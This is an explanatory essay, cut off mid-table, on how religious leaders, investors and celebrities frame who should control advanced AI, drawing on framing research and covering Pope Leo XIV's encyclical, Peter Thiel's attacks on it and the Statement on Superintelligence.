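# How public figures frame who should control advanced AI, and how this affects public opinion

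## What framing is, and two meanings of controlling AI

Advanced AI means the general-purpose systems that a few companies now train at great expense, and the more powerful ones they hope to train next. Some of these companies openly aim to build superintelligence, which is AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. Popes, actors, broadcasters, politicians and investors have all told large audiences who should decide whether anyone builds it, and on what terms. Few people in those audiences have studied how AI is governed, and the speakers they hear have already chosen what to present as the problem, who is to blame and what should happen next. Communication researchers call this framing. They have studied it for decades, but mostly in the United States and on older issues such as welfare spending and war, so their findings apply only by analogy until someone tests them on AI.

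### What a frame does

In *Framing*, Entman (1993) tried to clarify a term that social scientists were using loosely. He defined framing as selecting some aspects of a situation and making them more salient, meaning more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. A frame can define a problem, diagnose its cause, make a moral judgement and recommend a remedy. Entman's example is the cold war frame in American foreign news. Reporters treated civil wars abroad as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, atheistic aggression as the moral offence and US support for the other side as the remedy. A single sentence can perform several of these four functions, and some frames omit one or two.

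Suppose an invented company, Halden AI, announces that its newest model can break into hospital computer networks, and that the company will delay the release by a month to add safeguards. Three editors each write a headline about the announcement.

| Headline | Problem | Cause | Moral judgement | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Halden catches danger in its own AI and delays launch" | A faulty product | A defect that testing brought to light | The company behaved responsibly | Company self-restraint |
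| "No law stopped Halden from building an AI that hacks hospitals" | A gap in the law | Legislators who did not act | A private firm should not decide risks for everyone | State regulation |
| "Hospital-hacking AI is the latest machine nobody should build" | The technology itself | A race for ever more capable systems | Building it at all is reckless | A ban |

All three editors have the same facts, and none has written anything false. Only the editor who wants a ban comes close to stating the remedy outright. Readers of the other two headlines infer the remedy themselves, because when a problem is described as a gap in the law, a new law is the obvious remedy.

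The self-restraint headline also leaves out that the company was free to release the model anyway, and the regulation headline leaves out that the company chose to wait. Entman thought such omissions may guide an audience as much as what a frame includes. His example was the American debate before the 1991 Gulf War, when US news presented two remedies for Iraq's invasion of Kuwait: immediate war, or sanctions probably followed by war. Political leaders had tacitly agreed not to argue for negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait, so journalists did not treat it as newsworthy, few people came to support it, and leaders felt no pressure to raise it. Other options for controlling AI could be neglected in the same way if public debate were only about company self-restraint and light regulation. A single phrase can have a similar effect. Once everyone speaks of an "AI race", anyone who proposes stopping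 first has to explain why losing would be acceptable.

### Measuring the effect

A framing effect is a change in opinion that results from how someone presents an issue. Researchers usually look for one with a survey experiment, in which they randomly assign people to read different texts, then compare their answers. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a difference in answers larger than chance would likely produce is probably due to the texts.

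The best-known experiment of this kind, which Entman retells, is by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. The first would save 200 people for certain, and the second had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. When the options were described this way, 72 percent of participants chose the first. Other participants read about the same two programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die for certain, and under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22 percent of this group chose the first programme.

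Kahneman and Tversky's two descriptions are logically identical, so people whose choice depends on which one they read are being inconsistent. The Halden headlines, however, draw attention to different facts, and a reader who becomes more supportive of regulation after learning that no law applied may be reasoning well. Nearly all public talk about who should control AI uses this second kind of framing, in which speakers differ in what they emphasise.

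That makes it harder to say what the public actually wants. Entman imagines an issue that wins 40, 50 or 60 percent approval depending on which of three frames the pollster uses. Picking the highest figure is no more democratic than picking another. To identify the true figure, people would first have to agree on which frame was the fairest and most complete, and that is usually what they are arguing about.

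Finding a frame in a speech also doesn't prove that it influenced anyone. Entman locates frames in the communicator's mind, the text, the receiver's mind and the wider culture, and these frames need not match. Most American survey respondents supported the rights of people with AIDS when the question stressed civil liberties, and most supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health. But Entman points out that someone with firm views on civil liberties might reject mandatory testing however the question was framed.

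### Information, weights and cues

The same change in a poll can have different causes. Suppose a listener with no settled view hears a well-known figure call for a treaty banning superintelligence, and afterwards supports one. The speech may have given the listener a new fact, or it may have made a familiar worry seem more important. The listener may also have ignored the argument and trusted the speaker.

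The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman, in *Framing Theory* (2007), separate the first two possibilities with a simple model from psychology. A person's attitude is a weighted sum,

A = v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + …

where each v is how good or bad the thing looks on one consideration, each w is how much that consideration counts, and the weights add up to 1. Say the listener rates the treaty at +6 for preventing a catastrophe and −4 for holding back medical research. With equal weights the attitude is 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 4 = +1, which is lukewarm support. A speaker who dwells on catastrophe might shift the weights to 0.7 and 0.3. The attitude then rises to 4.2 − 1.2 = +3, although the listener has learned nothing. New information works on the v's. If the listener finds out that the treaty exempts most medical research, the −4 might shrink to −1, and with equal weights the attitude becomes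 3 − 0.5 = +2.5.

The numbers are made up. A change of weights is probably less lasting than a new fact, since the next speaker can shift the weights back, while the fact may stay with the listener. Chong and Druckman add that a frame works only if the consideration is already stored in memory, comes to mind, and seems relevant when the person stops to think about it. A comparison with nuclear arms control will have little effect on a listener who has never heard that treaties can limit weapons.

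A different theory, about elite cues, deals with trust in the speaker. An elite cue is a signal of where a known person or group stands, which other people use as a shortcut to forming their own opinion. "Elite" here covers anyone with a large public platform, whether or not they hold office. The political scientist John Zaller argued in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) that people seldom hold fixed attitudes on specific issues. When asked, they form an answer from whatever is uppermost in their minds, and political elites have a large influence on what that is. According to an axiom set out in *Zaller's RAS Model*, a summary of the theory, people resist messages that clash with their existing leanings only to the extent that they have the background knowledge to notice the clash.

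Twenty years later, *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (Zaller, 2012) restated the claim that many citizens, faced with more issues than they can follow, repeat the positions of the political figures they trust most. Zaller mainly meant party leaders, but he said the singer Bono and the radio host Rush Limbaugh could play the same role. His evidence includes a 2008 survey of registered US voters. Among the best-informed quarter, 84 percent of those who wanted higher taxes on the rich also wanted few or no limits on abortion, compared with 27 percent of those who did not. No obvious logic connects the two issues, and he suspects that people picked up both positions from the same leaders. He concedes that they could also have reasoned from their own values to both.

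Cues seem likely to work well in debates about AI. *Who Gets to Come In?* (Bin Afzal and Omosun, 2025), a conference paper on immigration, summarises earlier research in which cues worked best when the issue was complex, people knew little about it, and the speaker seemed to share their beliefs. The governance of AI easily meets the first two conditions, while the third depends on the speaker.

Zaller came to think that his book had overstated what elites can do, and two of his reasons bear on AI. The first is Gabriel Lenz's finding that American presidents and presidential candidates can persuade their supporters to adopt their positions on major issues, but that the supporters then give those positions little weight when they vote. So a celebrity might well change what people tell a pollster about superintelligence without changing anything they do. The second reason is that leaders often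 follow what they think voters want. In 1963 President Kennedy acted on the belief that voters would remove him from office if South Vietnam fell to communism, though polls at the time did not show such strong feeling. When a politician and their supporters agree about AI, then, the agreement alone does not show who persuaded whom. A survey experiment avoids this problem because the researcher decides who hears the message.

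### Credible sources and rival frames

Source credibility is how expert and trustworthy an audience takes a speaker to be. Druckman tested whether framing depends on it in *On the Limits of Framing Effects* (2001). In one experiment, he attributed statements about government aid to the poor either to Colin Powell, the retired general, or to Jerry Springer, host of a rowdy television talk show. In another, participants read about a Ku Klux Klan rally in an article that appeared to come from either the *New York Times* or the *National Enquirer*, a supermarket tabloid. The frames shifted opinion when they came from Powell or the *Times*, but had no detectable effect when they came from Springer or the *Enquirer*.

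Credibility and cues are easy to confuse because a famous name can supply both. Credibility leads listeners to take a speaker's argument seriously, while a cue lets them adopt the speaker's position without considering the argument. Credibility also varies with the subject. An audience might trust a pope on whether it is right to hand life-and-death decisions to machines, but not on whether engineers can switch the machines off. It might accept that the head of an AI company has the expertise, but distrust that person because of an obvious financial interest.

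Outside the laboratory, people hear more than one side. If a second speaker tells the treaty listener about the medical research that a ban would prevent, the weights may move from 0.7 and 0.3 back to about even. The attitude then falls from +3 to its original +1, so the two frames cancel out. Chong and Druckman found roughly this pattern in another 2007 article, *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, whose experiments included a proposal to limit urban growth. Opposing frames of similar strength tended to offset each other, but a frame that people found strong beat a weak one, even when the weak one was repeated. An experiment with a single message will therefore tend to overstate how much one speech can change opinion in a debate with competing messages, unless the other side has only weak arguments.

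### Technical control and political control

Almost anyone can support the phrase "keep AI under human control", partly because it has two meanings. It can refer to technical control, which is people's ability to direct, correct or stop an AI system, or to political control, which is the authority to decide which AI systems get built, who builds them and what they are used for.

Halden AI's engineers could succeed completely and still leave the company's five directors as the only people who can give the model instructions. The model would stop as soon as someone told it to and never exceed its instructions, so an engineer who wanted AI under human control would have it. A citizen who used the same words might be appalled, because nobody elected the five directors. Better engineering would not address that complaint and could even make the problem worse. Employees sometimes refuse an order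 they think is wrong, and a perfectly obedient system would remove that check on the directors.

Conversely, an international agency might have full legal authority over a model that no engineer can reliably correct, but that authority would have little practical effect. Political control requires some technical control to be effective, though technical control doesn't determine who gets to use it.

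Speakers often blur the two meanings, which affects what people see as the cause of a harm. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026), a sociological study of how people make sense of AI, cites a warning from Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio that debates about AI risk can confuse the autonomy of machines with the human autonomy behind the harm. "AI attacks hospital" sounds like a failure of technical control, but if someone at Halden had ordered the attack, the technical control would have worked. If pollsters ask whether humans should stay in control of AI, people worried about either kind of control will agree, and the total won't show how many had each worry.

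Public figures who do mean political control name five candidates for it:

- The companies that build the systems, which know them best and profit from them.
- National governments, acting through laws, licences or outright ownership.
- International bodies, on the argument that a rule in one country only moves the work to another.
- The public, through elections, referendums, citizens' assemblies or some form of common ownership.
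- Nobody, because the technology should not exist.

These answers can overlap. A government can leave daily decisions to companies and keep a veto for itself, and a parliament can claim to act for the public. The last answer, that nobody should have superintelligence, also requires a good deal of political control over everyone who might build it. Governments, and very likely an international body, would have to write a ban, watch for violations and punish them.

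In late 2026 a few companies hold most of that control. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which make the strongest publicly available models, decide for themselves what to train, when to release it and which customers to turn away. Their main promises to the US government, including the White House accord of September 2026, are voluntary, and Congress has passed no comprehensive law on the most capable models. The European Union's AI Act, however, places binding duties on makers of general-purpose models, a 2025 California law requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans, and China has its own rules. No international body has the power to stop a company from training a model.

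## What religious leaders say about who should control AI

Many people look to religious leaders for moral guidance. Nearly all the leaders who have spoken about AI defend human dignity, but far fewer say who should have political control of the technology. Pope Leo XIV, the first pope from the United States, has given the most detailed answer in *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity"), published on 25 May 2026. It is his first encyclical, a long teaching letter that carries more authority than his speeches or interviews. He signed it on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, the 1891 encyclical in which Leo XIII defended industrial workers against the owners of the new machines.

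### The argument of *Magnifica Humanitas*

Part of Leo's argument rests on an old Catholic doctrine that God intended the goods of the earth for everyone. People may own things privately, but they owe something to those who have little. Leo applies this doctrine to algorithms and data in paragraph 67. By this reasoning, Halden AI, the invented company with the hospital-hacking model, could own its model but would have no right to reserve the benefits for its shareholders and richest customers. In paragraph 161, Leo treats access to the benefits of innovation, including medical care, knowledge and tools, as a matter of justice.

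On who should make decisions about AI, Leo turns to subsidiarity, the Catholic principle that decisions belong at the level closest to the people they affect, with higher levels helping rather than replacing them. Pius XI gave the classic statement of the principle in 1931, when he was worried about the state, and conservatives have often cited it against big government since. Leo applies it to companies, arguing that in the digital world the "highest level" is often a company because it sets the terms everyone below it has to live by (paragraphs 71, 72 and 95).

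Suppose a town's schools use a tutoring program that runs on Halden's model. Halden decides what the tutor will discuss with a twelve-year-old, which conversations it stores, and when a new version replaces the old one. Teachers and parents decide only whether to use it. Under Leo's principle, Halden should leave those choices to the schools wherever they can make them, and give them the means to do so.

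The principle is harder to apply to the decision to build a model. A new system that could help someone attack hospitals in any country affects people everywhere, and no town or parish can decide on their behalf. Catholic teaching holds that higher levels should act when lower ones can't, so Leo can invoke subsidiarity against the companies and still appeal to the United Nations without contradicting himself. But he can't use the principle to determine exactly where a local matter ends and a global one begins, which is much of the dispute over AI.

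Paragraph 107 bears most directly on the difference between technical and political control. AI researchers use the word "alignment" for the work of making a system act on the goals and values that people intend. Leo grants that this matters, but says it is not enough if a few people choose the values. Even if alignment were perfect, everyone else would then have to live with a system whose moral rules they had no part in writing. This is the complaint against Halden's five directors, who had no mandate even though their machine obeyed them. Leo also writes that data, computing power and influence over regulation remain "in the hands of a few", and wants people to name "the new monopolies of AI". *Pope Leo Needs Trump to Tame AI*, by the conservative critic McCarthy, quotes this passage with approval.

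A company could answer that it publishes its values and consults outsiders about them. That would meet part of the complaint, but the company would still choose whom to consult and whether to listen. It is harder for Leo to say what should replace control by the few. He can't simply call for a vote on the values, because Catholic teaching holds that some things are wrong whatever a majority thinks. He also supports democracy only conditionally, writing that the Church values it "insofar as" it lets citizens take part, replace their leaders peacefully and keep small elites from monopolising power. So he wants both wider participation and the right values, but wider participation may not produce those values.

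Paragraph 108 treats data as a shared good. The idea has some intuitive appeal, since companies train their models on what millions of people wrote, drew and recorded. But quite different arrangements would fit that description, and each would put different people in charge. A public trust could hold the data and license it, a government could tax the companies that use it, or the people who supplied it could own a share of the results.

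Leo's best-known phrase is that AI must be "disarmed" (paragraph 110). According to *Machines Are Tools, Not Persons*, an article in Letters from Leo, a newsletter that campaigns for the Pope, he called the word strong but "deliberately chosen" when he presented the encyclical. The demand is partly about weapons, but he probably also means that companies and countries should stop using AI to gain power over one another. Paragraph 110 comes just after those on who chooses an AI's values and who has a claim to the data, while his passages on autonomous weapons come much later, around paragraphs 197 to 200.

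Leo asks different things of different groups. *Thiel attacca il Papa sull'IA* (2026), from the Italian news agency AGI, summarises his encyclical as calling on governments to set binding limits, above all on the battlefield. He calls international organisations, particularly the United Nations, "essential instruments", and he wants negotiated rules on digital technologies to protect civilians. He says communities should take part in decisions and share in the gains. Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race* (2026) reports his view that developers should work for the common good rather than profit. He also hopes politicians, unions, businesses and scientists will work together.

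These requests leave the hardest questions of political control open. Leo's principles do not identify who should decide when a government approves a model that an international body considers dangerous, or when a community rejects one that its government wants. They also do not settle what a country should do when its rivals refuse to sign a treaty. Some of this restraint is deliberate. 24 Chasa's *Ватиканът събра водещи световни експерти по изкуствен интелект*, a Bulgarian report based on a Vatican press statement, includes a passage of the encyclical that disclaims any definitive opinion on very specific questions and welcomes honest debate among experts. A pope who drafted the statutes of an inspection agency would be claiming expertise he lacks. But because the principles are so general, people who disagree sharply about control can all say they support him.

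### The address of 30 October 2026

Five months later Leo spoke to a group of AI researchers at the Vatican. The Pontifical Academy for Life, the Vatican's bioethics institute, organised the meeting with the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that has campaigned to prohibit superintelligence. The non-profit's chair, MIT physicist Max Tegmark, and Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell attended. The visitors also met the Vatican's AI commission, which Leo had set up in May. They discussed how people can keep real control of increasingly autonomous systems, who is responsible for decisions people make with a machine's help, and how to turn ethical principles into rules that are enforced.

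Leo XIV (2026) offered five considerations in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, the official Italian version of a speech he gave in English. He began by saying that the future of AI is not fixed, because people make the technology and can guide it, change it and, when necessary, reject some of its applications. He added that a reliable system that serves people is worth more than an extraordinarily powerful one whose consequences nobody can adequately foresee or control. This is a fairly strict demand for technical control, since frontier AI companies admit that they can't fully predict what their models will do.

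The pope's second point, that "machines are tools, not persons", got the most attention online (English wording from Arab News, *Pope warns AI agents are ‘tools, not persons’*). He said AI systems have no body, feel neither joy nor pain, and do not know from within what love or responsibility means. He therefore opposed giving them rights or legal personhood, which could obscure human responsibility and leave people who are harmed facing "a faceless entity".

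Leo combines two separate arguments here, one about what machines are and one about who is responsible for the damage they do. On the first, some philosophers and AI researchers think that a future system might have experiences, and they would want evidence before ruling it out. On the second, if the law treated Halden's model as a person, the company could blame the model, which has no money to pay and no fear of prison. That worry would remain even if machines could feel something. However, the law already treats companies as persons, and courts still sometimes hold their directors liable, so much would depend on how legislators drafted the rules. Calling a machine a tool also doesn't ensure that people can control it. Russell told the meeting that the leading developers are trying to build superhuman machines and admit there is a substantial chance that success would kill everyone. He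 fears that people will lose control of these machines even if the law is clear about who owns them.

The third consideration was that people must never hand over decisions on human life, freedom and the use of force, which should stay under human oversight that is "effective, informed and responsible". An officer who approves a hundred targets an hour because a program recommends them formally oversees the program, but is hardly informed. Leo's own examples included a person whose name appears on a list of suspects or in a border-control database, and whom officials may then treat as a mere piece of data. He encouraged the states due to meet in Geneva in November to take concrete steps towards a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

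After a fourth point about sharing the benefits of AI with those who most need them, he ended with what he called perhaps the most urgent challenge, which is that people already know many of the right ethical principles but lack institutions to put them into practice, especially effective international ones. He asked for shared standards, independent oversight and clear accountability, so that people can examine and challenge decisions about AI and get a remedy when it harms them. This is a little more specific than a general appeal to the United Nations because it lists what an institution would have to do, but he did not say whether that institution could stop a company from training a model.

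Pope Leo seems to have been expressing his own views, although the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, helped to arrange the meeting. The institute's chair told the meeting that strong moral leadership from the Vatican could put AI on a better path. Leo tied his five points to numbered paragraphs of an encyclical he had published in May, and none of them was a call to ban superintelligence. He spoke of rejecting applications, and gave more time to border databases and liability than to extinction.

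Leo XIV does not always say who should control AI. On 24 September, he said in *To the Members of the Pontifical Academy of Sciences* (2026) that greater power over the world requires a greater capacity to discern what serves human dignity and "to govern wisely". He did not say in that passage who should govern, and almost any AI executive could have agreed with it.

### Objections and replies

Leo is open to criticism on his own terms for including Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, among the speakers who helped him present the encyclical at its launch. Anthropic's leaders are among the few people who choose the values of a widely used AI system, an arrangement Leo criticises in paragraph 107, and an appearance beside a pope is very useful to a company that wants the public to consider it responsible. In *Address of the Holy Father Leo XIV* (2026), Leo thanked Olah by name, accepted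 his invitation "to walk together", and called it a sign of hope that people with such differences could listen to one another. In October Cardinal Michael Czerny, speaking for the Vatican's AI commission, likewise said that the Holy See wanted to hear from scientists, businesses and policymakers. Leo can listen to a company and still want to limit it, but he could have heard Olah's views without giving him a place on the platform.

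In November 2025, Pope Leo XIV sent a message to a Rome conference of Catholics who build AI. InfoVaticana's *Leo XIV calls for orienting artificial intelligence* (2025) reported his theme that all human invention shares in God's creative work and so has an ethical and spiritual dimension. The message was rather mild, since Leo praised innovation and asked for moral discernment. Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, replied online with a mocking meme that made no argument. He deleted it after other people in technology criticised him, according to Letters from Leo.

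Peter Thiel is an investor who backed Vice President JD Vance's entry into politics and co-founded Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies and police forces. On 30 June 2026 he told the Aspen Ideas Festival in Colorado that Pope Leo was "working for the Chinese Communists". The organisers did not record the panel but allowed reporters to take notes. Walters (2026) reported for CNN, in *Peter Thiel in Aspen*, that the audience laughed.

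Thiel explained his reasoning more fully in a podcast interview with Mathias Döpfner, the head of the German publisher Axel Springer, released on 24 September. "The Communist Party of China is not going to listen to the pope," he said (Constantin, 2026, *Peter Thiel says Pope Leo’s call to regulate AI helps China*). He argued that people in the United States might listen, so the encyclical would slow AI only in the West. Thiel said he was not calling Leo a Communist agent, only a "useful idiot", and conceded that the phrase might be too harsh (Letters from Leo, *A Useful Idiot for the Chinese Communists*).

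Thiel's insult drew the headlines, but his argument deserves an answer. He is surely right that a papal letter will have more influence in Washington than in Beijing. Whether that helps China depends on which of Leo's requests Americans adopt. If the United States alone gave up weapons that choose their own targets, it might well be at a military disadvantage, but letting people appeal when a program puts them on a border list would barely set it back in any race. Thiel doesn't distinguish between these requests. He also leaves out that Leo wants international rules, which would bind China too if governments could agree on them, so his objection is really about what happens if they can't.

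Leo has not addressed that case. In October he said that people who see AI merely as a race to win risk looking only at the finish line and forgetting those left behind. Letters from Leo presents this as a reply to Thiel, although Leo did not name him. His moral objection to racing will not satisfy someone who believes that the Chinese government would use a lead in AI to dominate other countries. Thiel's argument also has a gap, because winning is worth little if the winner can't control what it has built. The Vatican did not comment on the Aspen or Berlin remarks.

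Thiel also called the document an "anti-AI encyclical". Leo's speech to the Pontifical Academy of Sciences, given the day the podcast came out, suggests otherwise. He said that AI and robotics give reason to hope for a brighter future, and mentioned medicine, food, energy and human creativity before surveillance and weapons. *Peter Thiel's antichrists, Pope Leo, and the new arms race*, an essay in Catholic Outlook, responds to Thiel by likening Leo's position to that of John XXIII after the Cuban missile crisis. John's 1963 encyclical on peace moved the Church away from the role of chaplain to the West. On this view, popes have good reason not to take sides in a contest between great powers, and Thiel is blaming Leo for declining to do so.

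Behind Thiel's argument about China is another about the Antichrist, the figure in Christian teaching who opposes Christ before Christ's return. Thiel thinks the Antichrist may come as a world government that takes power by promising to protect people from AI, climate change or nuclear war. *Peter Thiel's secret lectures on Antichrist in Rome spark debate* (Lamb, 2026) covers the private talks he gave near the Vatican in March and two Catholic universities' denials that they hosted or sponsored them. In July, Thiel and Sam Wolfe published an essay that, according to Fortune (2026), portrays the Antichrist as a kindly administrator who speaks of safety, ethics and global coordination. National Catholic Reporter reports that Thiel's candidates for the Antichrist include Luddites who want to stop or slow technology.

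Thiel's frame is unusually complete. The problem is global tyranny, the cause is fear, the moral judgement is extremely severe, and the remedy is to refuse any world regulator. Secular people can also share the worry that members of a body strong enough to stop every dangerous AI project on earth might abuse their power or refuse to give it up. Leo's call for accountability and for decisions that people can challenge partly addresses this worry, but only if the body's members are themselves answerable to someone. Thiel's two arguments are also in some tension, since he argues both that international regulation is dangerous because China will ignore it and that it is dangerous because it will succeed everywhere. He could say that both outcomes are bad and either is possible, but he would then need to explain which is more likely.

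Catholic critics answered the Antichrist theory before the encyclical appeared. In March, Fortune (2026) quoted an article in *Avvenire*, the Italian bishops' newspaper, whose author accused Thiel of wanting to replace democracy and law with an elite "superplutocracy". The author also complained that Thiel's description of the Antichrist would fit anyone who sets limits on progress. The second objection is stronger, because if every proposed limit counts as evidence of evil, none can be judged on its merits.

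Thiel's latest charge, made in closed lectures in Nashville on 28 September and 5 October, is that Leo needed a popular cause to distract from the Church's child sex abuse scandals and found it in AI. Letters from Leo's *In Fourth Attack, Peter Thiel Accuses Pope Leo XIV of Using AI* quotes from recordings that Politico obtained. The newsletter replies that Leo raised AI with the cardinals on 10 May 2025, two days after his election, when he explained his choice of name by comparing AI to the industrial revolution that Leo XIII had faced. Leo XIV has also met abuse survivors repeatedly, including seven at Lourdes the day before Thiel's first Nashville lecture.

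The dates show that Leo did not take up AI at the last minute. They can't rule out the alleged motive entirely, since the scandals are much older than this papacy and survivors' groups still want him to do more. But Thiel offered no evidence for the charge, and evidence would not have affected the argument, because whether a few companies should choose the values of powerful machines does not depend on why the Pope raised the question. Thiel's own interests don't refute his argument either. Palantir could lose business if governments adopted the limits on military AI that Leo wants, which is a reason to check Thiel's reasoning carefully.

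Daniel McCarthy's criticism is the most useful of these, because he accepts most of what Leo says. McCarthy, who edits the American conservative journal *Modern Age*, agrees that a handful of executives should not control AI, that the public should know whose ethics go into it, and that technology companies must answer to a higher authority. But he disagrees about which authority that should be. He says Leo relies on the United Nations and loose partnerships and neglects elected national governments. Applying Leo's own standard, he asks how democratic most international organisations are when citizens can neither elect nor replace their leaders. He also thinks AI moves too fast for committees, so governing it requires a strong executive with a national mandate. In the United States, he argues, that means President Trump, and Leo would have to win over Trump's voters in their own language.

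McCarthy has the stronger argument about democracy, at least regarding the United Nations, but his alternative also has problems. An American president can bind American companies but not Chinese or European ones, and giving one person more power over AI is an odd way to address its concentration in a few hands, even if voters can remove that person after four years. Leo has also addressed national politicians. On 21 August 2026, in *To Participants in the Meeting of the International Catholic Legislators Network*, Leo XIV (2026) welcomed lawmakers whose theme for the year was AI's "Challenges, Chances and Control", and called it one of the defining questions of the age. McCarthy's advice about language rests on his view that Trump's supporters will not accept a case for regulation that also invokes the United Nations and global warming, however sound the rest of it is.

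### Other religious traditions

No other religious leader has written about the control of AI at comparable length, partly because Sunni Islam, Judaism, Buddhism and evangelical Protestantism have no single office that can speak for all believers. Many of these groups' documents on AI were also written before the current systems, when AI mostly meant facial recognition and recommendation software.

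American evangelicals issued one of the earliest statements in 2019, when the Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission, the public policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, released *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles*, signed by dozens of evangelical leaders. The opening articles state that God made people in his image, that machines can never have the same worth, and that no one may shift moral responsibility onto machines. Later articles cover subjects such as medicine, work, privacy and war. In the article on public policy, the signatories wrote that the public should help to shape policy on AI, and that neither developers nor governments should be left to set the norms. Leo also fears the companies, but he looks to public authorities for help, whereas the signatories distrust both. They did not explain how the public would exercise its role without a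 government to act for it.

The Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, passed a resolution on AI in 2023. Its delegates called on civic, industry and government leaders to develop, regulate and use the technology with great care, and to uphold the unique nature of humanity. The delegates did not rank these groups, so supporters of industry self-regulation and supporters of government licensing could both cite the resolution.

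In May 2025, the evangelical pastors Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez wrote an open letter to President Trump supporting AI tools that cure diseases and solve practical problems, but opposing autonomous machines smarter than humans that nobody knows how to control. They wanted him to lead, and suggested that he have advisers consider what AI should do as well as what it can do. They appealed to an elected president in terms his supporters would recognise, which is close to the approach McCarthy later recommended to the Pope. They also went further than Leo did in October, because they objected to building a certain kind of system, not only to some uses.

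The main document on AI shared by Muslim, Jewish and Buddhist leaders is the Rome Call for AI Ethics, which the Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life launched in 2020 with Microsoft and IBM among the first signatories. Muslim and Jewish representatives signed in January 2023. They included delegates of the Chief Rabbinate of Israel and of the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace, which the Islamic scholar Abdallah bin Bayyah leads. Buddhist leaders and others from Asian religions signed in July 2024 in Hiroshima, a setting that gave weight to their warnings about technology and war.

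The Rome Call's signatories commit themselves to six principles: transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. They also encourage new regulation, particularly where AI threatens human rights. But the commitment is voluntary, and most of the people who have to carry it out design and sell the systems, so in practice it leaves companies in charge and relies on them to behave well. Archbishop Renzo Pegoraro, who heads the academy, said on the day of the encyclical's launch that the current debate gives the Rome Call "very strong confirmation", according to Rome Call's *Archbishop Pegoraro* (2026). The six principles still allow a company to choose its model's values alone, and on this point Leo has moved beyond the Rome Call.

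Some Jewish authorities have treated control mainly as a matter of liability. In 2019 the law committee of Conservative Judaism, a mostly American movement, approved a legal opinion by Rabbi Daniel Nevins on AI and autonomous machines. Nevins asked who is responsible under Jewish law when such a machine causes harm, and whether it can perform religious duties on a person's behalf. His concern that people should not escape responsibility through their machines is close to Leo's point about the faceless entity. Settling whom a court should blame after an accident still leaves legislators to decide who may build the next model.

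Orthodox Christian leaders have mostly spoken in more general terms. Ten of the self-governing Orthodox churches met in Crete in 2016, without the Russian church, and issued an encyclical with a section on science and technology. The bishops warned that technology could be used to manipulate human freedom and treat people as mere means. They also observed that scientific knowledge does not move the human will, since people may know the dangers and carry on as if they didn't. They proposed moral and spiritual renewal as the remedy and assigned no task to parliaments, regulators or companies.

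## What celebrities and joint public statements ask for

The Future of Life Institute released the Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025. More than 800 prominent people had signed it by then, according to The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025). Several religious leaders also signed. The one-sentence statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in".

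### One sentence, many reasons

The signatories range from Prince Harry and his wife Meghan to Steve Bannon, chief strategist in Donald Trump's first White House. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* also lists the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and the Pope's AI adviser Paolo Benanti. (The institute gives money to Transformer's publisher.) Others include the actor Stephen Fry, the musician will.i.am, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that runs its own campaigns, called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

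Anyone else could sign too. The statement's site, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, has shown 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. The institute lists 134,015 on its open letters page, probably because it updated the two pages at different times. Neither total is strong evidence of public opinion, because people who sign petitions are not a representative sample. The poll that the institute released with the statement is better evidence.

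Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, collected short explanations from individual signatories for the institute's press release, and their reasons differ. Fry called superintelligence "a frontier too far". The historian Yuval Noah Harari said it was completely unnecessary, and the evangelical pastor Johnnie Moore called creating it immoral as well as dangerous. These sound like reasons never to build it. Bengio, however, described what scientists must work out "to safely advance toward superintelligence". The computer scientist Stuart Russell said the proposal was not a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. So some signatories treat the two conditions as a route to superintelligence, while others would probably still object if both were met.

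The first condition concerns technical control, and the second comes closer to political control. But the signatories don't say who would judge whether either has been met. To judge the first, a government could ask its national academy of sciences, a treaty body could survey researchers in every member country, or the companies could point to their own scientists. Public buy-in might mean a referendum, a vote in parliament or a favourable poll, and the signatories don't specify which country's public counts.

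Buy-in also gives the public less power than control would. If Halden AI won a referendum on building a superintelligence, voters would have given permission once, but the company's five directors would still decide what the system did every day after that.

People who disagree about who should control advanced AI can sign the same statement as long as the only question is whether to stop developing it. Moore had already asked President Trump to lead on AI, Benanti advises a pope who puts his hopes in international institutions, and Bengio wants the public to have a much stronger say. Their coalition would probably split once someone proposed lifting the ban, and it might split much earlier, over who would write the ban and inspect the data centres.

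### Five statements compared

Other joint statements on AI differ in how much they ask for and whom they ask.

| Statement | Organiser | Signatories | Demand | Who would be in control | Means of enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Center for AI Safety | AI scientists, other academics, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Treat the risk of extinction as a global priority | Nobody named | None |
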